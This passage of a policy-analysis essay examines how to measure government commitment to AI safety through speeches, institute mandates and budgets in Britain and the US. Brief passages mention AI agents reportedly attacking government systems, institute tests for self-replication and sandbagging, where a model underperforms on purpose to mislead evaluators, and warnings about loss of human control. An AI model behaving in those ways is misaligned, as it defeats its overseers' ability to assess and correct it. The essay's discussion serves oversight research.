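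The share can mislead too, because it also falls when most new passages are about AI in schools and hospitals. The analyst should therefore publish both numbers.

Who raised the subject also matters when counting safety language in Hansard. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, using a procedure that lets backbenchers argue for a new law in a short speech. The government opposed the bill, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Sobel's speech adds to Parliament's count of safety language but is not evidence of what ministers wanted. A minister's answer to a question is weaker evidence than a statement the minister chose to make, because the questioner picked the subject.

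### British speeches from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of it. In January 2025 Keir Starmer launched Clifford's action plan with a speech that presented being left behind as the bigger risk. A month later his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at a security conference in Munich.

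The emphasis on opportunity lasted into 2026. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, opened her first conference speech in the job with vaccines, penicillin and the genetic code, and promised that the government would seize the opportunities of technology (*Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall’s Speech at Labour Party Conference*, 2025). In June 2026 Starmer, in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, told the industry that it was always tempting to jump straight to the future, but that he preferred to start with what was already happening, beginning with Warrington.

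Burnham replaced Starmer the following month. At the UN General Assembly in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up a single set of global standards for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 29 September he told the Labour conference that Britain would put AI "centre stage" during its G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted a global code to capture AI's benefits "whilst being clear-eyed about its risks" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the other select committees' chairs. By then he thought the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

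These speeches are consistent with a decline in safety language after 2023 and a return in late 2026, but differences in occasion and audience alone would have produced much the same pattern. Sunak was promoting a summit on the dangers of AI, while Starmer was launching a plan for growth. At London Tech Week, Starmer was speaking to technology vendors.

Comparing speeches from similar occasions removes some of this problem. Burnham's conference speech is best matched with Starmer's *PM Keir Starmer’s Speech at Labour Party Conference 2025*, because both were given by a Labour prime minister to the party's annual meeting. The comparison is fair but very imprecise, because such speeches cover the whole of government and leave little room for AI, so one extra sentence could double the count.

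The change of prime minister is harder to control for. In early July, Naughton (2026) remarked in *The six principles of AI* that if Burnham had thought much about AI, he had kept it to himself. By late September, Burnham was raising AI at the UN. He may care more about AI than Starmer did, but he also took office shortly before reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the US and Canada, and nobody knows what Starmer would have said after the same reports.

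Burnham's change in tone between September and November is better evidence, because the speaker and the office stayed the same. He told MPs that events and advice had led to a change of "posture". The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before, people at the AI companies had told him that governments needed to intervene, and Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attention that rises with a run of cyberattacks may fall again when the attacks leave the news, so monthly figures are more informative than a single total for 2026.

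### Vance in Paris and Burnham before MPs

A raw count of safety terms would make JD Vance appear concerned about safety in his speech at the Paris summit, because it would include his skeptical remarks. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also suggested that large companies that ask for safety regulation may be protecting themselves from competitors.

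Coding each passage for the speaker's attitude solves most of this problem. Vance's speech is still mixed, because he conceded that not all safety concerns should be abandoned. A fair coder would record that sentence as a qualified acceptance and the others as dismissals.

Burnham's evidence to MPs has the opposite problem. In his opening answer on AI, which ran to about 900 words, he never said "safe" or "safety", by a hand count. But he used "risk" three times, quoted the institute's warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and demanded that humans remain in charge. A count of "safety" would rank Vance's Paris speech above Burnham's answer, although human readers would immediately recognise that Burnham was more concerned about safety.

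The Prime Minister's Office published a news story the same day that is about as long as Burnham's answer and contains "safe", "safely" or "safety" six times. Burnham told the committee he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, but in the news story's opening summary the promise is to put "AI safety" there. The press reports followed the official wording. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also wrote that the prime minister was putting AI safety first. If an analyst used transcripts for one year and press releases for the next, safety language could appear to surge without any change in what ministers said aloud.

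Counting words by debate instead of by speaker would cause another error. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, used the word "safe", and someone searching carelessly would wrongly attribute it to the prime minister.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The largest study of parliamentary speech about AI, Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), covers AI and work, not AI safety as a whole. Its "threats" are usually lost jobs, worse jobs or closer surveillance by employers, and someone who warned only about engineered pathogens would not appear in the main results. It is useful here for its method and for what it suggests about governments and oppositions.

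Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the UK and the US, between January 2023 and April 2026. They used debates in the lower or only chamber and left out procedural remarks. A broad word search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which classified 5,317 of these as linking AI to work, 3,076 of them directly. Searching broadly first makes sense for a rare subject, because the model can filter out false hits but can't recover speeches that the search missed.

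They measured attention in three ways:

- Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026.
- Speeches about AI and work also rose as a share of all speeches, but stayed well below 1%.
- Speeches about AI and work rose from 18.0% to 33.8% of speeches about AI.

AI speeches with no link to work fell from 82% to 66% of the AI debate. But multiplying these figures by the AI debate's share of everything said in these parliaments suggests that such speeches grew from about 0.87% to 1.13% of the total. Safety could likewise have lost much of its share of the AI debate over these three years while MPs spent more time on it. The study did not code speeches for safety, so it can't show whether this happened.

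For each relevant speech, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could receive more than one label. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers 2.3%. Even the regulation category is a poor proxy for safety in these data, because its largest topic, at 36.1%, was copyright and protection for creative industries and the media.

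Parties talked about AI and work to a similar extent but described the topic very differently. About 90% of radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis presented AI as a threat, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs.

Chueri and Törnberg validated the model thoroughly. One person coded 538 speeches, and the model agreed with that person 97.8% of the time on whether a speech linked AI to work (kappa 0.95). A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for difficulty, and kappa dropped to 0.68. They did not give the model the speaker's party or the hypotheses, which guards against one source of bias, though the speaker's side is often clear from the speech itself. The scores for threats and responses somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because they calculated them only on speeches that both the human and the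 model had already judged relevant.

After allowing for party family, country and year, the study found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption. Opposition parties were more likely to mention threats and favour regulation. These differences between government and opposition were smaller than those between party families, and the study doesn't show that entering office causes a party to change its language.

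If holding office affects how politicians talk about AI, an analyst could mistake a change of government for a retreat from safety language. Labour moved from opposition to government in July 2024, so a series of its speeches from 2023 to 2025 might turn towards opportunity for that reason alone. The analyst would have to compare Labour's ministers with the Conservative ministers before them. Burnham doesn't fit the general pattern, since he became more alarmed after taking office. The study's data end three months before he became prime minister.

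### Detecting frames with an open-source model

Older studies that used commercial models are hard to repeat because those models change and disappear. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, tried a freely available model, Llama 3, on 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned AI. The debates contain 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences.

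The model first identified sentences that framed AI in a particular way and summarised them. It then proposed 83 possible frames from the summaries. Kubli merged and discarded these until 11 categories remained, including "AI Benefits", "AI Risks", "AI Concerns" and "No Frame". Finally, the model rated how well each frame fitted each sentence from 1 to 7 and selected the best fit.

Two research assistants had independently coded 1,250 sentences. The model correctly judged whether a sentence contained a frame 84% of the time. It made no false detections but missed 22% of the sentences that contained one. It identified which frame a sentence contained with 79% accuracy, a recall of 0.74 and a precision of only 0.40. If that precision held for "AI Risks", 60 of every 100 sentences the model labelled that way would be mislabelled.

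Kubli also reports an F1 score of 0.73 for this task. F1 normally combines precision and recall, and a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.74 would give 0.52, so the published figures probably average over the frames in different ways. Precision matters most for a study of safety language. Sentences that belong to other frames end up under "AI Risks", so the risk count could rise simply because politicians were talking more about AI's benefits.

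The test was also easier than real use would be, because Kubli kept only the 996 sentences on which the two assistants agreed. This removed the fifth of the sample that people found hardest. Some of the errors may matter little, since "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns" are similar categories that someone studying safety could merge. Kubli acknowledges that the method is less precise than expert coders. On these figures, an open model of that generation could pick out sentences for people to read, but its unchecked totals would be poor evidence of a trend.

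### Talk and action in Britain, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, British ministers promised to lead the world on AI safety but declined to commit to a law on frontier AI. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September in support of Sobel's bill, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

At the Labour conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners,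 but one that pays for its data may go ahead. Copyright law also does not address whether the finished model is dangerous.

The better arguments for waiting are that the leading developers are mostly American, so a British law would have limited reach, and that a hasty law might regulate the wrong thing. But ministers could soon no longer say that nobody knew what a bill should contain, because on 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British rules, including no legal power to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

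Twelve days later Burnham set out four principles that cover some of the same subjects. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should be kept from bad actors. But he proposed these principles as the basis for an international agreement. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent but did not propose to make them do so.

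The bill his office did name, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, toughens the rules for essential services such as energy and water, brings data centres into scope, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It deals mainly with organisations that might be attacked, and much less with companies whose models might help attackers. After the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government also promised an amendment that would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

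Burnham did take some action. He set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI, ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and received new money from the Budget for testing models. Barker reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack. The government's willingness to worry bank customers suggests that it wanted to do more than sound concerned.

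Neither Burnham's answer to Byrne nor his office's account of the day contains a commitment to legislate on frontier models. He had been in office for little more than four months, so whether he had promised a law is a fairer test than whether Parliament had passed one.

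## The names and mandates of the safety institutes

A research institute's mandate is harder to change without consequences than the emphasis of a minister's speeches, because the institute hires people to carry out particular tasks. Commentators have nevertheless paid more attention to the institutes' names. The two best-known institutes, Britain's AISI and the US centre now called CAISI, both dropped the word "safety" from their names between February and June 2025.

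### Comparing two mandates clause by clause

The analyst compares the tasks in the founding document with those in later texts and marks each one as kept, dropped, added or reworded. A short press release may omit a task for lack of space, so it is sensible to mark a task as dropped only if a later text explicitly excludes it or a full list of the institute's work omits it.

The starting point for AISI is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a policy paper that UK ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023. It gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information. The priorities for evaluation were misuse, societal impacts, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control.

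The texts from February 2025 are much shorter. They include the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and the speech Peter Kyle gave in Munich the same day. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025), a trade association, dates to 6 May, contains a fuller list. The table compares the three stages.

| Task | November 2023 | February 2025 | May 2025 agenda | Mark |
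|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Evaluation priority | Main focus | Cyber misuse; dual-use science | Kept |
| Loss of control | Evaluation priority | In the speech, not the press release | Autonomous systems | Kept |
| Testing safeguards | Evaluation priority | In the speech | Safeguard analysis | Kept |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed under two priorities | Not mentioned | Human influence | Kept |
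| Power over the release of models | None | None | None | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Excluded | Not a research area | Dropped |
| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | Not mentioned | Not a research area | Dropped |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cybercrime only | New team with the Home Office | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Effects on society | Democracy, trust in institutions | Not mentioned | Jobs, markets, infrastructure, overreliance | Reworded |
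| Sharing information | Governments, companies, academics, the public | Security agencies, allies | Mainly governments, security agencies, developers | Reworded |
| Which models to test | The most advanced, open or closed | Any country's, open or closed | Frontier models | Reworded |

Five of the eleven tasks were kept, three were reworded, two were dropped and one was added. These totals depend on how finely the analyst divides the founding document into tasks. If "societal impacts" were a single task, it would count as reworded and no task would count as dropped. If each of the six harms listed under that heading were a separate task, three (privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination) would count as dropped. The analyst should therefore publish the list of tasks with the totals.

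### Bias, freedom of speech and work that "won't change"

According to the February press release, the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, Kyle promises that its work "won't change". These statements can both be true only if the staff were not working on bias before the renaming.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle used the present tense when he said that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start.

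The UK institute's founding document listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms that evaluations would investigate, and suggested building tools to check training data for bias. When the government launched the institute, it promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Jackson (2025) compared that promise with the new text and called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

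Kyle was wrong about the tasks that the government had given the institute's scientists, though he may have been right about how they spent their time. The founding document described what early evaluations would "likely" cover, and an institute can plan work on a subject and then do little of it.

The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because the founding document never mentions it. The closest passage is a plan to test whether models could help run large disinformation campaigns, so Kyle was ruling out a task nobody had assigned. He was probably thinking of American critics, some of whom regarded "AI safety" as a cover for censorship. In the same speech, he praised US companies for taking the lead on security risks.

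Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance. An analyst should therefore check whether another team still does a task before counting it as abandoned. That became harder in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves responsibility for misinformation to the culture department and AISI to the Cabinet Office, but doesn't name a new home for the work on bias.

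### Two meanings of "security"

The change of name was smaller than it looks, because the UK government also changed what it meant by "security". The glossary in the institute's founding document defines "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attacks such as model theft. Under these definitions, a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem. The document put both safety and security in the institute's scope.

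In 2025 Kyle used "security" for weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, most of which the glossary would have counted as safety. The new word covered most of what the old word had covered, except bias. An analyst who applied the 2023 definitions to the 2025 name would wrongly conclude that the institute had dropped nearly all its work and switched to guarding models against theft.

The most serious mistake would be to code loss of control from the press release alone. The press release mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. In Munich, however, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. In his written statement, he also raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves and called the institute critical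 to dealing with them. Anyone who coded only the press release would wrongly report that Britain had dropped the gravest item on its list, when the minister responsible had drawn attention to it that day.

Official summaries of the UK institute's mission use neither "safety" nor "security". In April 2024 the government's *AI Safety Institute* page gave the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By November 2026 its *AI Security Institute* page described the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. The audience narrowed from humanity to governments, but "risks" is more direct than "surprise", and reducing risks is more ambitious than warning about them. A dictionary of safety terms that included "risk" would count more safety language in the newer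 mission.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American change went further. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In its founding vision, from May 2024, the institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support other institutions working on AI safety. The vision covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

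In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the replacement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page lists his statement under a title that calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The statement itself sets out the centre's tasks, which can be marked in the same way as AISI's:

- Testing models under voluntary agreements with developers was kept.
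- Writing guidelines was reworded, since the guidelines would now concern the security of AI systems.
- The range of risks was narrowed to "demonstrable" ones, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Individual rights no longer appeared.
- Assessing rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, was added.
- International work was reworded almost beyond recognition. The founding vision had the institute leading a network on the science of safety, while Lutnick wanted the centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

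The word "demonstrable" could exclude a lot from the centre's work. Evaluators can show that a model helps a novice write malware, but it is harder to demonstrate that people might lose control of a system nobody has built yet. A strict reading would have excluded loss of control in 2025. By late 2026, after accidents during the testing of leading models, the same word would have excluded much less, so the scope of a mandate can change without any change to its text.

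The clause on foreign regulation matters more than the narrowing because it gave the centre a new kind of job. Whereas Britain removed a subject from its institute's research, the US government asked a scientific body to defend the interests of the companies whose products it tests, at least against foreign regulators. Defending those companies could conflict with testing their products, for instance if a foreign government wanted to require a safety test that the centre's scientists considered useful.

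Before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported, citing two sources, that the administration planned to keep "Safety" in the institute's new name. An early draft of the press release, which one source had seen, gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

The draft is good evidence that some people in the administration still found "safety" acceptable in early 2025. It also suggests that officials could consider a new name without planning to change the work much. But it doesn't show that the final mandate was the old one under a new name. The clause about burdensome regulation doesn't simply continue earlier international work, so officials may have rewritten the tasks as well as the name after the draft. One person's description of an early draft isn't enough to determine how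 much they rewrote.

### The network and the consortium

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that contributed to the US institute's work.

The consortium was named after an institute, so it could hardly keep its name once the institute had changed its own. The network had a similar problem, because Britain and the US no longer had "safety institutes". An analyst who counted all four renamings as separate governments or agencies turning away from safety would largely be counting the British and American decisions twice.

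The network's members named it after what the institutes do, when they could have copied Britain and called it a network of security institutes. Governments can accept such a name without agreeing on which dangers matter. Measurement and evaluation had been central to the institutes from the beginning, so the new name describes their shared work fairly well, but it no longer gives the purpose of that work. A later government could use the network to compare models' commercial performance, and the name would still fit.

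### Do the names record a change of priorities?

Carvao (2025) argued that the American name matters and that the one-letter change from AISI to CAISI was deliberate. In his view, it marked a turn from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable to the public towards innovation, speed and competition. Kyle and Hogarth took roughly the opposite view of the British change, arguing that the new name described existing work more accurately.

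The institutes' output offers a test of the two readings. If the British institute's new name reflected a real change of priorities, its research after February 2025 should have moved away from loss of control and from harms with little connection to national security. If the renaming was mainly presentational, research on those topics should have continued.

Work on loss of control continued after the renaming. A month later, in March 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out plans for technical solutions to both misuse and loss of control. The institute's May research agenda describes 50 tasks for measuring whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. The institute also planned to test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms so that evaluators underestimate it. Its later *Frontier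 AI Trends Report* has separate chapters on loss of control and societal impacts.

Some of the AI Security Institute's research would be hard to describe as security work. Its agenda includes the emotional bonds people form with chatbots, and whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. The institute surveyed more than a thousand people about whether chatbots should behave like humans. In 2025 it also started work on society's resilience to AI, on subjects such as job losses and overreliance. In October 2026 its homepage featured a study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, next to a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. The page still described the aim as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

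Counting publications by topic would nevertheless make research on persuasion look more important than research on pathogens, and would miss many of the tests of models. The institute left its work on dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology that could help make weapons, out of the published agenda because the work is sensitive. Kyle told his Munich audience that results from testing models would go to allies but not to the public.

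The number of models tested has the same weakness, although the kinds of model tested are informative. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. The homepage comparison found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The founding document already included open models, so this was a change of emphasis within the existing mandate.

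The growth in staff is also evidence against a retreat from safety. The AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. After it became the AI Security Institute, its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants for outside research. These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show how the renaming affected staffing, because much of the growth may have come in the year before it. "Technical staff" may also be a broader category than "researchers". The totals don't show how many people work on each subject, and the founding document gave no grant figure to compare with the £15 million.

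Most of this evidence comes from the institute's own website, and the institute has reasons to present its work as consistent. But published studies and test results are harder to embellish than mission statements. Britain's name change was probably mainly presentational, though the institute also seems to have made real changes by cutting work on bias and adding work on crime.

For the US, Carvao's reading is closer to the truth. The US institute kept testing models after it was renamed CAISI, but the purpose of the testing partly changed. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models on performance, cost and security. Testing the security of a widely used foreign model is useful safety work, while comparing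 its price with that of American products serves competition and follows from the tasks that Lutnick added.

The US centre's later history also shows how little a name can reveal about influence. The centre was on its third name by November 2026, but its staff reported informally to the White House, which suggests that officials there had found a use for its expertise. Whether the institutes had enough money for their tasks is a separate question, and Axios thought the answer would be a key sign of the administration's priorities.

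### AISI in late 2026

AISI moved closer to the centre of government in 2026. According to Jackson, Kyle had told technology executives soon after the 2024 election that a planned AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The bill never appeared, and the July 2026 reorganisation instead moved the institute into the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office planned for a new AI Taskforce, serving the prime minister, to set overall AI strategy. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the taskforce on security.

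An institute that reports to the centre of government is likely to get more attention from the prime minister, but may find it harder to publish conclusions that embarrass him. Websites can be unreliable evidence of when such a move happened. The institute's own site still placed it in the abolished science department on 30 November, four months after ministers announced the transfer.

Ministers also gave the institute more international work. In October, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it would take a significant role in technical standards, and he promised a first list of areas for progress that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) added that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham was offering its expertise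 to other countries. These tasks extend the original mandate, since the founding document had envisaged evidence to support international rules.

The clearest example of continuity is the letter that the institute's directors sent to Burnham on 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The government published the four-page letter the next day at Burnham's request (AI Security Institute, 2026). In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne reproduced, the directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They expressed similar uncertainty in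 their warning about human control.

The directors were blunter about existing defences, finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same report attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The difference matters when coding the institute's views because the quoted passage is more cautious about how far the process will go.

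The warning closely matches the 2023 mandate. On loss of control, the UK government's founding document had proposed tracking whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might lead to rapid advances. Three years later, the institute, whose name no longer included "safety", warned the prime minister about that possibility. The warning directly served its mission to minimise surprise.

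The institute's powers also stayed the same. In 2023 the government said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not decide whether companies could release their models. In Munich, Kyle assured companies that its testing was not a barrier to the market. In November 2026 Burnham could still only offer developers independent evaluations. The institute still needed companies' permission to inspect their most advanced systems, even as it warned that AI might advance beyond human control.

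## Budgets and spending

AISI has no legal powers, so what it can do depends largely on how many researchers it can hire and how much computing it can use. Because both cost money, a change in its budget is better evidence of ministers' priorities than a change in its name. But governments describe their spending plans in words as well as figures, and the two can suggest different priorities.

### Budgets as texts

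On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury previewed that month's Budget in a news story. Under the heading "AI Security", Chancellor John Healey promised £415 million for four projects. By a hand count, the 287 words under that heading include "risks" three times but never "safe" or "safety".

The amount of text about each project is a poor guide to its cost. The National Cyber Shield, which is to defend British networks with AI agents, is described in 57 words and has a budget of £60 million. AISI has 48 words of description and £120 million, and a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure has 26 words and £70 million.

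Journalists described the same package in different terms. Hürriyet Daily News called it funding for AI safety. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) led with cyber defence. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) mentioned British tech firms in the headline and put AI safety first in the opening sentence. A count based on headlines would mostly measure editors' choices of wording.

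The main Budget document gives AI less prominence than Healey did in Parliament. The opening passage of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists energy bills, social housing and national security as the big challenges facing the country, and does not mention AI. Healey told MPs the same day that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", as Koopman reported.

Departmental accounts have similar problems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AISI until July 2026. In her opening statement to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), Liz Kendall uses the word "safe" once, about children online. The department's most senior official, Emran Mian, calls AISI the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research, and reports that it has tested more than 30 advanced models. A later paragraph on AISI's work gives no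 cost, while the next lists £180 million for a national time signal and £71 million for a backup to satellite navigation.

### From announcement to outturn

An announcement is a minister's promise of money, and it may not specify when the money will arrive. An allocation is the amount a finance ministry assigns to a department or project. In Britain, this usually happens in a spending review covering several years. An appropriation is legal permission to spend. The US Congress grants it in annual acts, and the British Parliament does much the same when it approves departments' Estimates. Outturn, the final stage, is the amount a department reports that it spent.

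The amounts can change at every stage. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British government departments, found that DSIT had spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. This underspend was about eleven times AISI's annual budget and could have included all of that budget or none of it.

Whether a department's budget rose or fell in a given year depends on the baseline. In its supplementary estimates memorandum for 2024–25, DSIT asked Parliament for a capital budget of £13.3 billion, which was 4.2% less than its original plan for the year but 7.3% more than it had spent the year before.

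Multi-year totals can also confuse readers. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, but the news agency AAP reported that it would receive only A$3.5 million in the current financial year. AAP also put the British institute's annual budget at $120 million. That figure is apparently in Australian dollars, which makes it roughly £60 million, but readers could confuse it with the extra £120 million from Healey's Budget.

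One of the few figures for actual spending (outturn) on AI safety in Britain is for a single event, the Bletchley summit. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request puts the department's spending on the summit at £27.7 million in 2023–24. An analyst who included the summit in a yearly series would find a steep fall in safety spending the following year, even if AISI had kept all its staff. DSIT answered the request in 18 days, so it could be worth requesting AISI's outturn the same way.

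Figures for actual spending (outturn) are also published late. DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026 went to print in July 2026. If the government spends any of Healey's new money before April 2027, the spending will probably not appear in published accounts until summer 2027, so for now the financial evidence about autumn 2026 consists of spending promises.

### AISI's money from 2023 to 2026

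AISI grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI models, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The later figures come from AISI, press reports of the June 2025 Spending Review, and the Treasury's October 2026 story.

| Source of the figure | Sum | Years covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce announcement, April 2023 | £100m | Unclear | Unknown |
| AISI's website, about the end of 2025 | £66m | Each financial year | £66m |
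| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240m | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m |
| Budget preview, October 2026 | £120m extra | Not stated | £30m, if spread over the same four years |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the AI Security Institute's £240 million as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27. Dividing £240 million by four gives £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million on the institute's website. On these figures, the first spending review after the institute lost "safety" from its name cut its funding slightly.

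The conclusion that the institute's budget was cut depends on how many years the £240 million covers, and that detail is missing. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. If the £240 million was all for the first three years, the average is £80 million a year, a rise of 21%. Four years is more likely, since the British government classes most research spending as capital.

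Inflation makes the four-year figure worse. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, keeping the buying power of £66 million from 2025–26 over the next four years would take

66 × (1.025 + 1.025² + 1.025³ + 1.025⁴) = £281 million

so £240 million would be a real cut of about 15%. The institute's own costs may rise faster than general prices, because it competes with AI companies for staff.

The October 2026 money probably reversed any cut. If all £120 million falls within the same four years, the total becomes £360 million. Spread evenly, that is £90 million a year, up from £60 million and 28% above the inflation-adjusted figure. If the institute spent all the extra money in a single year, its budget would triple to £180 million and then shrink again. The schedule matters almost as much as the amount because researchers are hard to hire for one year.

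Ministers may also have promised some of the £240 million in 2023. In the institute's founding document of November that year, they promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Recording the full £240 million as a new commitment to safety in 2025 could therefore count a 2023 decision in the wrong year.

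AISI also has resources that its budget may not include. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it directs grants. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* covered a programme that ministers announced at the Seoul summit, and the institute now advertises more than £15 million in grants. Adding the grants to the £66 million annual budget could count some money twice, because the larger grant figure may include the smaller one and the budget may include part of both.

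The institute's actual spending is unknown. The table of spending by main area in DSIT's accounts has twelve lines, and none is for AISI. If its costs are in the line called "Other", they can't be identified. That line rose from £271 million to £600 million in 2025–26, and AISI's spending could have doubled or halved without being noticeable in an increase that large. The department spent £15.5 billion in total, and £66 million would be 0.4% of that.

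AISI's move to the Cabinet Office will make its funding harder to track over time. The institute's money will disappear from the science budget partway through 2026–27, even though its total funding may have grown.

### Re-announced money and the rest of AI spending

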